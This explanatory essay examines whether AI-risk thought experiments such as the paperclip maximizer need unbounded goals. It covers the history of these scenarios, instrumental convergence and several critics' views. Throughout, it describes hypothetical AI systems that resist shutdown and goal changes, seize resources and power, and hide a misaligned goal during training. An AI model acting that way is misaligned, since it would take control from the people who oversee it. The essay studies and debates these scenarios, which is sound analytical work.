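# Unbounded objectives in AI risk thought experiments, and whether the scenarios require them

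## Where the scenarios come from, and what "unbounded" means in them

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, whose only aim is that there be as many paperclips as possible. The machine takes over the Earth, and then whatever parts of space it can reach, because making paperclips takes matter and energy, not because it is hostile to people. Philosophers and AI researchers have told the story since 2003, along with similar ones about machines that try to settle a mathematical conjecture, compute the digits of pi, or count grains of sand. In each, a harmless-sounding aim leads to *resource capture*, which means taking control of matter, energy, computing power or money, limited only by what the machine can reach.

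Critics object that these scenarios work only because they give the machine an unlimited or badly specified aim. Defenders reply that a modest aim, even making just 32 paperclips, can lead to the same outcome. Much of the argument depends on the meaning of "unbounded", which can describe at least four things. The scenarios differ in which of the four they involve, and one of the best known gives the machine a goal it could finish.

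### From Minsky's remark to Bostrom's papers

The scenario that usually comes first in histories of the idea is from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. Readers know it second-hand, from one sentence in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (2003). Russell and Norvig report, without dating the remark, that Minsky suggested a program for solving the Riemann hypothesis might seize all the planet's resources to build bigger supercomputers. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero, and mathematicians have looked for a proof since the nineteenth century. The scenario would work equally well with any problem hard enough that more computing would help.

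A second line of discussion took place on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technological change argued about what superintelligent machines would do. In March 1999 a member named Billy Brown wrote that he could not see such a machine caring about its supply of atoms, which seemed too prosaic to him. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (1999) replied "Why not?" in *RE: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. List members were therefore discussing whether even a very advanced machine would have a use for ordinary matter four years before the earliest mention of paperclips found in the list's archive.

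That paperclip example dates from 11 March 2003, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and a founder of the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described to the list the kind of hostile AI that worried him. He wrote that he would have been less disturbed if he had expected such systems to have any qualities besides "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips", but he did not explain the example.

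The first developed version came that summer in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), a six-page paper given in Baden-Baden and published in a conference volume. It uses the paperclip example twice. Bostrom first uses it to argue that artificial minds need not share human motives. He writes that one could build a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity, but one could equally build a superintelligence with a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, which would resist any attempt to change that goal. He later uses the example to show what could go wrong. A well-meaning team of programmers might make "a big mistake" in designing the goal system and end up with the paperclip machine, which would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom also describes a subtler failure,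 in which the machine brings about a world that looks desirable to us now but lacks something essential to human flourishing.

Bostrom returned to the example nine years later in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), which describes three machines. The first only aims to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. The second calculates decimal places of pi indefinitely. The third maximizes the total number of paperclips in its "future lightcone", a physics term for all the places and times that a signal leaving the machine now could ever reach. Bostrom adds that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human-like values.

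Other writers have added scenarios, and *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, an online forum where much of this discussion takes place, covers several of them. A machine with the goal of eliminating cancer could achieve it by killing everyone who might develop the disease. A machine that measured human happiness by smiles might rearrange people's faces, or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling ones, an image from a 2008 work by Yudkowsky. The entry's version of the Riemann machine converts all available mass into "computronium", the most efficient computer processors that physics allows.

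### Who said "paperclips" first, and to what end

Credit for the paperclip example is disputed. Yudkowsky's post is the earliest known public use, about four and a half months before Bostrom's talk. But conference papers are due well before the conference, so Bostrom may have written his before March. He cites two of Yudkowsky's works for other points but credits nobody for the example. Yudkowsky believes he told the story in an earlier message, in more detail, and in February 2023 he offered $200 to anyone who could find it, but nobody appears to have done so.

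LessWrong's wiki entry has changed its account of the machine's origin as the argument has continued. In an early version, the editors wrote that Bostrom was the first to describe it, in 2003. A later version traced it to conversations between Bostrom and Yudkowsky around that year, and the current one traces it to Yudkowsky's post to the Extropians list. Yudkowsky has the earlier date in the public evidence, but the gap is too small to show which of them had the idea first.

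The more substantial disagreement is about which failure the story was meant to illustrate. Bostrom's programmers write a *misspecified goal*, one that omits or distorts what they wanted, and the machine pursues it as written. Yudkowsky says he had a different failure in mind. In a conversation with the podcaster Sam Harris, which MIRI published in transcript as *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018), he complains that retelling has distorted the original into a tale about a factory whose AI takes over the universe. He argues that the first general AI will come out of a research laboratory, where nobody will be foolish enough to ask it for paperclips. The problem he foresees is that developers do not know how to give a system a particular goal and make it keep that goal, so the system may pursue something random instead. In his version the paperclips are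 molecular shapes that happen to look like paperclips, and they stand for any such goal that is "worthless even from a very cosmopolitan perspective".

Researchers now call the two problems outer and inner alignment failure. In an outer failure, people give the system the wrong goal, while in an inner failure, they train it toward one goal and it ends up with another. LessWrong's editors renamed their entry "Squiggle Maximizer" to keep attention on inner failure. They had first written as fact that inner failure was the original lesson, but later wrote that Yudkowsky "has since stated" so. The later wording is safer, because the sentence in the 2003 post does not include how the machine got its goal, and the transcript records a recollection from fifteen years later. Bostrom's paper has no factory AI, and there is no sign that he was retelling someone else's story and getting it wrong.

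The difference affects whether developers can choose a goal with a stopping point. If the fault lies in what the programmers wrote, they could in principle have written "a million paperclips" instead of "as many as possible". If the goal emerges from training in a way that nobody controls, then nobody decides whether it has a stopping point. A developer might ask for a million of something and get a system that tries to get as many as it can of something else. Both versions of the story leave open how much of the danger comes from bad specification, since each begins with a machine that already has its goal.

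The paperclip story has also spread beyond the literature. In 2017 it became a browser game, *Universal Paperclips*, in which the player acts as the AI. Business Insider's *A seemingly benign viral game about paperclips* describes players making and selling paperclips and unlocking upgrades that make production more efficient, until the game more or less plays itself. Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk* traces the game to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where the machine converts the Earth and then "increasingly large chunks of the observable universe" into paperclips. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang suggests that technologists in Silicon Valley may find the story so plausible because they know companies that behave this way, pursuing their own ends and ignoring the harm to everyone else. His comparison addresses why the idea is popular, not whether a machine would act as the story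 describes, but a firm that always prefers more profit to less is a familiar example of an aim without a natural end.

### What the scenarios share

Stripped of their props, the stories rest on the same five premises:

1. The machine has one final goal.
2. It is capable enough to overcome whatever resistance it meets.
3. Matter, energy and computing power help it to reach the goal.
4. It values nothing else that would count against taking them.
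5. It arrives at no point where it stops taking them.

Yudkowsky has laid out part of this argument in numbered statements, which Caplan (2016), an economist who doubts the danger, reproduces and answers one at a time. The first is the *orthogonality thesis*, which Bostrom formulates as the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The next is that an AI need not hate people to harm them. People are made of atoms it could use for paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. Caplan readily grants that AIs are not "automatically nice", which is most of what orthogonality contributes to the story.

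In the MIRI transcript, Yudkowsky defends the idea, which many readers resist, that a brilliant mind could have a pointless aim. He supposes that a powerful stranger offered our civilisation a million dollars' worth of resources for every paperclip it made. To earn the reward, people would find ways to make a great many paperclips, and they would also keep growing food, research better methods and defend themselves against anyone who threatened the work. A machine that valued paperclips for their own sake would face the same planning problem, and he sees no reason why it would solve it any less well. This is a good argument that such a mind is possible, but it doesn't show how likely anyone is to build one. Bostrom's thesis is likewise about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible, and he notes that it may be hard in practice to give a superintelligence whatever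 goal one chooses.

The conclusion that Bostrom's machine would expand depends heavily on its capabilities. The machine is a *singleton*, an agent with no serious rival, and it has von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that can repair and copy themselves. With such probes, he argues, colonising much of the observable universe would require only the resources to build and launch one that works. An agent may not find expansion worthwhile if it lacks an efficient way to gather resources, cannot turn raw matter into something useful, or has competitors that got there first. Bostrom acknowledges this and adds that strategic considerations between powerful agents may qualify his examples in ways that nobody yet fully understands.

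The scenarios leave out competing values. The paperclip machine has a single goal, and human life is not part of it. A machine that cared even moderately about the people in its way would weigh their loss against the gain in paperclips, and the result would depend on how much it valued each.

The remaining feature is the absence of a stopping point. In the paperclip story, this comes from the wording of the goal, since a machine told to make "as many as possible" can always make more while there is metal left. The goal in the Riemann story has no such wording, so something else must keep that machine going. Working out what that could be requires a clearer picture of how these imaginary agents choose.

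### Final goals, instrumental goals and expected utility

A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because that helps with a final goal. For an office worker, paperclips are instrumental because they hold sheets of paper together. For the paperclip maximizer they are final, so it values them whether or not they have a use. The two kinds of goal were easy to confuse from the beginning. In February 2004, on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, replied to Keith Henson, who had suggested that a machine turning everything into paperclips might start to think about their purpose. It might then switch to plastic, or to report covers, which do a better job, or stop making paper fasteners and make magnetic media instead. Those changes would make sense for a manufacturer whose final goal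 is tidy documents or satisfied customers, but a machine that valued the paperclips themselves would have no reason to make them.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals share some instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist, first treated the idea at length in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom adopted the underlying idea but disliked the word because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He points out that most people file a tax return every year without having a drive to do it. They file because trouble with the authorities would interfere with nearly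 everything else they want.

Bostrom lists five instrumental goals, and the paperclip machine illustrates them all. It has a reason to survive, since it can make more paperclips if it still exists. It has a reason to keep its present goal, since it would make fewer paperclips if that goal changed. Greater intelligence would improve its plans, and better technology would yield more paperclips from the same steel. It can use resources both as raw material and as a means to the other four goals. The reasoning is much the same for a machine that computes digits of pi. Even a trivial errand gives a machine some reason to survive, since, as Stuart Russell observes, it cannot bring the coffee if it is dead.

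Bostrom's claim is weaker than popular versions of it. He writes that reaching these instrumental goals would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He does not claim that every agent will pursue them, or that each will want as much as it can get of everything on the list. An agent with access to reliable expert advice, for example, may have little use for more intelligence of its own. A reason to acquire some resources is also not enough to give an agent a reason to acquire all of them, and the dispute about unbounded goals should be about what more that would take.

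Writers on the subject usually make the reasoning exact with a tool from decision theory. A *utility function* gives every possible outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. The agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so it takes the average of the numbers, weighting each by its probability. This average is the action's *expected utility*:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

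Here *a* is an action, the sum runs over all possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of *o* if the agent takes *a*, and U(o) is the utility of *o*. A *maximizer* is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility, even if it is only slightly better than the next best.

A hypothetical machine can choose between two plans. It can run its own factory and be certain of making one million paperclips, or it can seize every steel mill in the region, with a 90 per cent chance of making ten million and a 10 per cent chance that the owners switch it off before it makes any. If its utility is the number of paperclips, the first plan has an expected utility of one million and the second has 0.9 × 10 million, or nine million, so it seizes the mills. If its utility is instead 1 for any outcome with at least a million paperclips and 0 for anything less, the first plan scores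 1 and the second 0.9, so the same machine with the same abilities stays in its factory. The example is simplified and its certainty is unrealistic, which will matter a good deal in the discussion of limited goals. But it shows that "an AI that wants paperclips" is an incomplete description unless it specifies how the AI's utility varies with the number of paperclips.

Multiplying every utility in the formula by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change the ranking of the actions. A machine that scores itself in millions of paperclips behaves just like one that scores itself in single paperclips. The size of the numbers therefore has no meaning by itself, and only the comparisons between outcomes affect what the agent does.

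### Four senses of "unbounded"

In the mathematical sense, a utility function is unbounded if, for any score, some conceivable outcome scores higher. The number of paperclips is one example. A *bounded utility function* has a ceiling that no outcome can exceed, whether or not any outcome reaches it. Both definitions cover all conceivable outcomes, including those the agent cannot bring about.

People often use "unbounded" more loosely, to mean that the agent always prefers more. An *open-ended goal* is one for which more is always better within the attainable range, and its opposite is a *limited goal*, which the agent can complete. An open-ended goal does not require an unbounded utility function. Suppose a machine with *n* paperclips has a utility of n/(n + 1). One paperclip gives it 1/2, two give 2/3, and a thousand give 1000/1001. The utility never reaches 1, so the function is bounded,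 but each additional paperclip still raises it. The millionth paperclip would add very little, but if the machine is a maximizer and loses nothing by making that paperclip, it will make it anyway.

A goal can also be unbounded in scope, so that what happens anywhere and at any time counts towards it. Yudkowsky's undated reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* defines the machine as one whose utility is proportional to the number of paperclips multiplied by the number of seconds each lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. Bostrom's phrase about the future lightcone has the same effect. But one could also imagine a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in one warehouse by midnight on Friday. That goal is still open-ended, but its scope is tiny. The machine would have no reason to make paperclips on Mars, and it would have nothing left to do after midnight on Friday.

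Bostrom argues that a narrow scope may do little to restrain the machine's behaviour. A superintelligence that cares only about what happens in a small volume of space, such as that of its home planet, could still use the rest of the cosmos. It could build computers elsewhere to work out better ways of using the local resources, and defences to protect them. He reaches a similar result for an agent that discounts the future exponentially, so that a paperclip next year counts for a little less than one today, and a paperclip in a million years for almost nothing. This agent could still have reason to keep expanding, because discounting shrinks the drawbacks of sending out another probe in a million years by the same factor as the benefits, which leaves the comparison between them unchanged. Both arguments depend on expansion taking few resources, and the second does not apply to a hard deadline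 like that of the machine in the warehouse, which cannot use steel that would arrive on Saturday.

In its remaining sense, "unbounded" describes effort. The limit, or lack of one, is in how the agent chooses, however modest its utility function. A maximizer will make any amount of effort for the smallest improvement in expected utility, provided that the effort doesn't sacrifice anything it values. A *satisficer* accepts any action whose expected result passes a set threshold. Given the same goal, the satisficer may stop at the first workable plan while the maximizer keeps searching for a better one. The argument that a machine with the goal of making 32 paperclips would never stop checking its work relies only on this sense. Yudkowsky's entry uses "bounded" differently, for an agent with limited thinking ability, which can compare only the actions it has evaluated. He notes that the main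 idea still holds, since such an agent takes whichever of those actions it expects to produce the most paperclips.

The most famous unbounded machine, Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, faces a bound. Its colonisation wave moves outwards at some fraction of the speed of light, and its resources grow quickly while the front is passing through planets or galaxies and slowly in between. But the expansion of the universe is accelerating and carries remote regions permanently out of reach, so the rate of growth eventually falls to zero. The machine therefore has a finite amount of matter to work with. If that matter has mass M and the lightest object that counts as a paperclip has mass m, the machine can never have more than M/m paperclips. The true limit is somewhat lower, since some of the matter must go into probes and tools. Paperclips come in whole numbers, and a set of whole numbers with a ceiling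 has a largest member, so there is a highest attainable score, N.

The machine is therefore dangerous because it prefers more paperclips all the way up to N and will do anything to get the next one, not because its utility function is unbounded. Suppose its designers replace the plain count with the fraction n/N and cap the score at 1. The new function is bounded, but it ranks every attainable outcome exactly as the old one did, so a maximizer that believes it can make no more than N paperclips will behave the same way under either. Its behavior can differ only if it gives some probability to outcomes beyond N, perhaps because it suspects that its physics is wrong. Yudkowsky's definition needs one further assumption, because a paperclip that lasted forever would add to the total without end. If paperclips decay, or the universe does not last, his total is finite too. The scenario does not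 need the "infinite number" in the 2003 post, which was a figure of speech.

Minsky's machine, by contrast, has the goal of solving one problem, the Riemann hypothesis. Its natural utility function therefore has two values, 1 if the problem is solved and 0 if it is not, and a second proof would add nothing. With such a function, the expected utility of a plan is the probability that the plan leads to a solution. Suppose the machine has a 40 per cent chance of ever finding a proof with the computers it has, and a 70 per cent chance with all the computers on Earth. If it is a maximizer and cares about nothing else, it takes the computers. Encyclopedia accounts of instrumental convergence nonetheless use the Riemann scenario to illustrate what can follow from an "unbounded" goal. The goal itself is limited, but there is no limit on the means the machine may use or the effort it will spend while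 the answer is still missing.

If neither a proof nor a refutation follows from the machine's axioms, it will search forever. The goal would still have a definite point of completion, and the machine would fail to reach it because of a fact about mathematics. The scenario also doesn't depend on anything happening after the proof, because Minsky's machine does its damage before it reaches its goal. The 32-paperclip machine, by contrast, has already met its goal and carries on because it cannot be certain that it has.

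The table sorts five of the scenarios by the four senses, taking each goal as its author words it.

| Scenario | Utility function with no upper limit | More is always better | Concern for all of space and time | Effort without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Yes on paper, though the attainable score is finite | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Digits of pi, indefinitely | Yes on paper, though the attainable score is finite | Yes | All of time; the place makes no difference | Yes |
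| As many smiles as possible | Yes on paper, though the attainable score is finite | Yes | Yes, if smiles anywhere count | Yes |
| Solving the Riemann hypothesis | No | No | No, although there is no deadline | Yes, at least until the solution |
| Counting the sand on Boracay | No | No | No, one island only | Yes, by assumption |

Only the last column has the same answer in every row. The sand-counter fits least well with the view that these stories are all about insatiable goals, because the island holds a finite number of grains and one correct count would finish the task. Yet Bostrom names this machine in his conclusion, together with the other two, as an agent that would in many situations have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate threats to itself. He uses the word "unbounded" as a condition in one place, where he writes that an agent would put a very high value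 on making itself more intelligent "if the agent's final goals are fairly unbounded" and it is in a position to become the first superintelligence. He sets no such condition for resources, and claims that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a singleton to seek them without limit.

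## The case that the danger depends on open-ended goals

A reader can accept that a paperclip maximizer would behave as Bostrom describes and still doubt that the story has much to do with machines anyone would build. At its strongest, the argument for this doubt has four premises:

1. Taking everything within reach benefits an agent only if each further gain in resources still helps with its final goal.
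2. When an agent can complete its goal, and has a set time and budget for doing so, further resources soon stop helping.
3. The tasks that people want machines to do are limited in this way, or break down into parts that are.
4. Greater intelligence does not turn a limited goal into an open-ended one.

The scenario therefore assumes a goal that nobody needs to give a machine. Somebody might still give it one, by accident or out of greed, and the result could be terrible. But if the argument is right, resource capture is a danger of one kind of design, which developers could decline to build, rather than of intelligence as such.

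### When more resources stop helping

Bostrom argues that a machine with no social rivals could still use extra matter to think faster, run for longer, keep backups and build defences, and that these projects could easily consume more than one planet. People usually want far more than they need to stay alive, partly for comfort and largely for status, friends and influence, but he calls it "entirely unwarranted" to infer that such a machine would be content with enough computers to run its own mind. His argument depends on how few resources expansion takes as well as how useful it is. If it takes as few as he expects, it could be worthwhile even if what it added was "somewhat marginal". An agent whose goal gained nothing from another planet would have no reason to spend any resources going there.

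He similarly expects agents to want intelligence only where it is worth the effort of getting it. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, since an animal that never moves again has few problems to solve. His agent with "fairly unbounded" goals, at the other extreme, has the strongest incentive to improve itself, because a decisive lead could let it shape the future of life from Earth, and all the cosmic resources within reach, to suit its preferences.

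Bostrom probably uses "unbounded" to describe a goal with a wide scope, for which more is better over a very large range. The word "fairly" suggests this, since the mathematical sense of "unbounded" has no degrees. Sceptics can reasonably ask why he drops the condition when he turns from intelligence to resources. His answer is that even a machine with a limited goal could keep using resources to check its work, as long as this doesn't conflict with its goals.

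### Drexler's bounded tasks

K. Eric Drexler defends the claim about tasks most fully in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He expects advanced AI to take the form of many services, such as translation, design and programming, rather than a single agent with plans for the world. One service would be developing new services, so the collection could come to do anything people wanted from a general-purpose agent.

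Drexler's main example is machine translation. The system turns one text into another, and then the task is over. Knowing more history, chemistry and psychology would improve its translations, but however much it knew, its goal would still be to translate the sentence in front of it. Protecting itself or gathering resources would waste effort, so developers who optimize the system for both quality and efficiency would tend to remove such behaviour. Drexler makes unusual use of the orthogonality thesis, arguing that if any level of intelligence can go with any goal, then a superintelligence can have a very small goal. Instrumental convergence, he argues, holds only for "goals of indefinite scope and duration". He adds that many useful systems, including those that prove theorems, are not agents in any conventional sense.

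According to Drexler, a typical service delivers "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Bounded results mean that more is not always better, bounded resources limit the machine's effort, and bounded times mean that the machine's goals do not extend to the distant future. His argument therefore relies on three of the four senses of "unbounded" and does not depend on whether the utility function has a mathematical ceiling.

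An anecdote in his own report shows why he needs all three limits. Around 1990, Marvin Minsky remarked to him, or in his hearing, that a machine with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery. The remark resembles the Riemann story, and it shows that a narrow subject is not enough to make a goal safe. A game of chess ends, but "best possible" sets no standard of play that would be good enough, and nothing in the goal limits the preparation.

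What restrains Drexler's translator is that its objective counts efficiency along with quality. Suppose, as a made-up case, that *c* units of computing produce a translation of quality 1 − 1/c, so that more computing always improves it a little, and that the objective subtracts a price *p* for each unit:

score = 1 − 1/c − p × c

The score is highest when c, the number of units used, equals 1/√p, where p is the penalty per unit. If the penalty is 0.0001, a maximizer uses 100 units and stops, although one more would make the translation slightly better. If the penalty falls to a hundred-millionth, it uses 10,000. If it can take computers that the objective does not count, the penalty is zero and using more always raises the score. A limit on resources is therefore a reliable protection only if it is part of the machine's goal, because a machine that is merely held to a fixed budget has a reason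 to get around it.

It is harder to judge whether AI has developed as Drexler expected. Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he concluded that his conceptual model fitted reality "quite well", although language models had turned out very different from anything he had anticipated. He was judging his own work, and a good fit would show only that limited services are practical, not that developers will stop at them.

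### Who would ask for as much as possible?

The premise that people set limited tasks is the most open to attack, because profit is a very common aim and has no limit. An investor who could give a machine an account and tell it to make as much money as possible would have an obvious motive to do so, and a better translation service would be no substitute for someone who just wants the money.

Drexler concedes that AI systems with open-ended goals could be dangerous. He imagines a system driven by reinforcement learning, a method that uses rewards to shape behaviour, with access to the whole internet and the goal of maximizing the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet on a fall in prices and then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. He also warns of "enormous risks" from autonomous corporations that maximize profit without constraint.

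He replies that a company can keep its open-ended aim and still give its machines only limited jobs. Designing an engine part, for example, is a task that ends, whatever the firm wants in the long run. People have good reason to let machines make fast tactical decisions, in markets and on battlefields, but strategic decisions carry higher stakes and leave time to weigh advice, so he thinks the incentive to hand them to machines is weak. This is persuasive for an owner who can tell good advice from bad and has time to wait, but less so if rivals let their machines act at once, or if the machine is so much better at strategy that checking its advice only adds delay.

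When a manager finishes one contract and chooses the next, the manager supplies the desire for more profit. If a machine chooses instead, it needs a standard to choose by, and "whatever makes the most money" is the obvious one.

Drexler grants that something like instrumental convergence already occurs in the economy as a whole, where useful software stays in service and competition keeps improving technology. He calls these tendencies *tropisms*, a word biologists use for the way plants grow towards light, and denies that they amount to the will of a single agent. The distinction helps predict what any one system will do, but it is less helpful for judging whether resources could end up outside human control, since many firms and machines, each seeking a little more, might bring that about without anyone planning it.

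The premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. People could probably get most of what they want from machines with limited tasks, but some have reason to ask for more, so a sensible person might give the kind of instruction the scenario requires. A profit goal can still be bounded in some ways. An order to earn as much as possible from a fixed sum by the end of the quarter is open-ended in amount but narrow in scope, like the order for paperclips in one warehouse by Friday.

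### How far a goal has to reach

Some researchers who take the danger seriously also think it depends on an AI having broad goals. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that advanced AI could irreversibly undermine human control over the world. But they point out that Stuart Russell's coffee-fetching machine needs to survive only until it has fetched the coffee. They are concerned about *broadly-scoped goals*, which apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations, because such goals lead to similarly broad instrumental goals.

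People who make this case also argue that if a system has the wrong goal but plans only for the moment, it will reveal that goal during training, when developers can correct it. A system with a long-term goal may have reason to behave well until training is over.

Drexler thinks useful systems can do without broad goals, but Ngo and colleagues expect training to produce some, partly because developers may train systems directly on jobs such as running large organisations.

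This argument needs goals that are unbounded in scope, one of the four senses of "unbounded", but scope alone does not lead to resource capture. One of their own examples of a broad goal is following instructions, which could apply in any situation and at any time, yet a machine can achieve it by doing what people ask. The more threatening cases add a goal of getting as much of something as possible. In one, a system has learned two goals, honesty and making as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, a wide search for profitable strategies will probably turn up some that it classes as honest and we would not. A machine that needed only a modest sum would have less reason to search so far.

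### Wanting power and taking all of it

Whether a machine would seek power is a separate question from how much it would seek. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith accounts for this in his argument that AI may cause an existential catastrophe, which Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reproduces in six premises. One premise is that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans "in high-impact ways", and another is that the problem will scale to "the full disempowerment of humanity". A system that took a little extra computing time would have sought power without satisfying either premise. The premises require power-seeking on a large scale, but they don't require that more power always be better for the machine. They could also be met by many systems that together disempower humanity, even if none would take that much power alone.

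Thorstad, who is also a philosopher, doubts the argument, and he separates three claims that people often run together under the name of instrumental convergence:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
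- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

In his definition, Bostrom asserts Goal Realization and infers Goal Pursuit from it. Thorstad gives an example of why the inference may fail. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. We cannot predict what an agent will do just from knowing what would serve one of its goals, because it may have others.

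We also can't tell how far an agent will go just from knowing that it pursues something. Thorstad, for example, pursues money in the sense that he hopes to be paid every month. Few people who want money rob banks, and very few try to rule the world, which most would find unappealing even if they thought they could do it.

The example exposes a gap in the reasoning, but it gives no reason to think that machines would stop where people do. Thorstad stays out of the bank because of values that the paperclip maximizer lacks by definition. The maximizer will pursue power if power helps, and to a catastrophic degree if more power keeps yielding more paperclips. A machine with a limited task and no other values would also take whatever power helped, but it might not need much. For machines with a single goal, then, whether the pursuit of power becomes catastrophic depends largely on whether the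 goal is open-ended. For machines that value other things too, it also depends on what those things are and how much the machines value them.

A second value does not always prevent the catastrophe. In what Thorstad calls *rapid swamping*, an agent cares about some goal so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. Suppose a machine counts this harm as a loss of 2, and its utility from *n* paperclips is again n/(n + 1), which never reaches 1. No number of paperclips could make up for the harm. If each paperclip is instead worth a millionth of a unit, with no ceiling, the machine gains from any takeover that yields more than two million extra paperclips. Capping utility made no difference to a machine that cared only about paperclips, but it can decide the outcome here because this machine weighs the paperclips against the harm. Even so, Thorstad's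 argument does not require utility to be unbounded in the mathematical sense, because the comparison depends on the largest gain the machine could actually achieve.

He claims only that the leading arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, including some mathematical theorems, fail to establish it, so it could still be true. He also sets aside a doubt about whether AI systems really have goals and optimize for them as expected-utility theory describes.

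### Amodei's objection to the single-minded agent

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, presses that doubt in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He outlines the usual argument that AI models will seek power, then criticises it. According to this argument, developers train a model on tasks such as writing apps, proving theorems and designing drugs. Gaining power helps with all of these, so the model learns either a general tendency to seek power or a way of reasoning that leads to it, and carries this over into the real world. Every task on that list can be finished, so this version of the argument does not start from an open-ended goal, and it is not enough to reply that people set limited tasks.

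Amodei raises a different objection, that the argument assumes models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and choose whatever means will achieve it. He says Anthropic's researchers have found something far more complex. Models acquire a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the human writing they first learn from, and later training seems to select among these more than it gives the model a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out a method from the goal alone. For example, a model that has learned how accountants balance the books can use their methods without considering other means, such as taking over the bank.

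This criticism bears mainly on effort, one of the four senses of "unbounded". Amodei's "narrow" goal could be limited or open-ended, and a machine whose only goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips would be as monomaniacal as one whose only goal was to make as many as possible. His evidence comes from his own company's research, and he has a commercial interest in how people see its models, though he spends much of the essay warning about what such systems could do.

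Amodei still sees a danger. Models develop strange behaviours for many reasons, and he expects some of these to be focused and persistent, and some to be destructive. A model might take what it has read about morality to an extreme and decide that it may exterminate humanity because people eat animals. Or it might conclude that it is playing a video game whose goal is to defeat all the other players. Neither case requires a goal for which more is always better, and the video game would end once the last opponent was defeated. If Amodei is right, developers who avoided open-ended goals would still have to deal with such behaviour.

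## The case that the fault lies in badly specified goals

Other critics accept the single-minded, brilliant machine for the sake of argument and object to the wording of its goal. They say that no competent designer would build something so powerful and tell it only to make paperclips, and that anything so intelligent would know its makers did not want to be turned into paperclips. Either claim could fail without the other, because a careful designer might still end up with a machine that has the wrong goal, and a machine that understood its makers perfectly might still ignore what they wanted.

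### Foolish designers and literal-minded machines

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes both claims in his book *Enlightenment Now*, from which Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018) is adapted. He lists several of the scenarios: a machine told to maintain the water level behind a dam might flood a town, one told to make paperclips might use up the reachable universe, and one told to maximize happiness might put everybody on a dopamine drip. He calls these stories "self-refuting" because they require people who are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but would give it control of the universe without testing it, and an AI that can rewire brains but makes elementary blunders of misunderstanding. He says that only in a television comedy would a robot respond to "Kill the light" by pulling out a pistol. In his view, intelligence includes working out what a speaker means and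 choosing an action that best satisfies conflicting goals.

In the dam example, the town floods because the goal leaves out the people who live there. His complaint isn't about unlimited goals, because this goal has a limit: raising the water above the set level would be no better.

Pinker's claim about machines is also hard to reconcile with the distinction he draws earlier in the same piece between intelligence and motivation. He uses it to explain why a clever machine need not want to dominate anyone: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." By the same reasoning, a clever machine need not want to do what we meant. Interpreting an instruction is an ability, but acting on the interpretation requires a goal. Pinker could answer that engineers will supply the goal, since they develop technology gradually, test it and keep adjusting it, but then his case depends mostly on the designers.

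### Safeguards and the coffee robot

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer then at Facebook, defended the designers in a public exchange in 2019. A LessWrong member preserved it as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. The exchange began with *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argue that animals evolved a survival instinct and machines did not, so a machine's intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". This answers the fear of a machine that lusts for power, but it doesn't address what happens if we set a bad goal.

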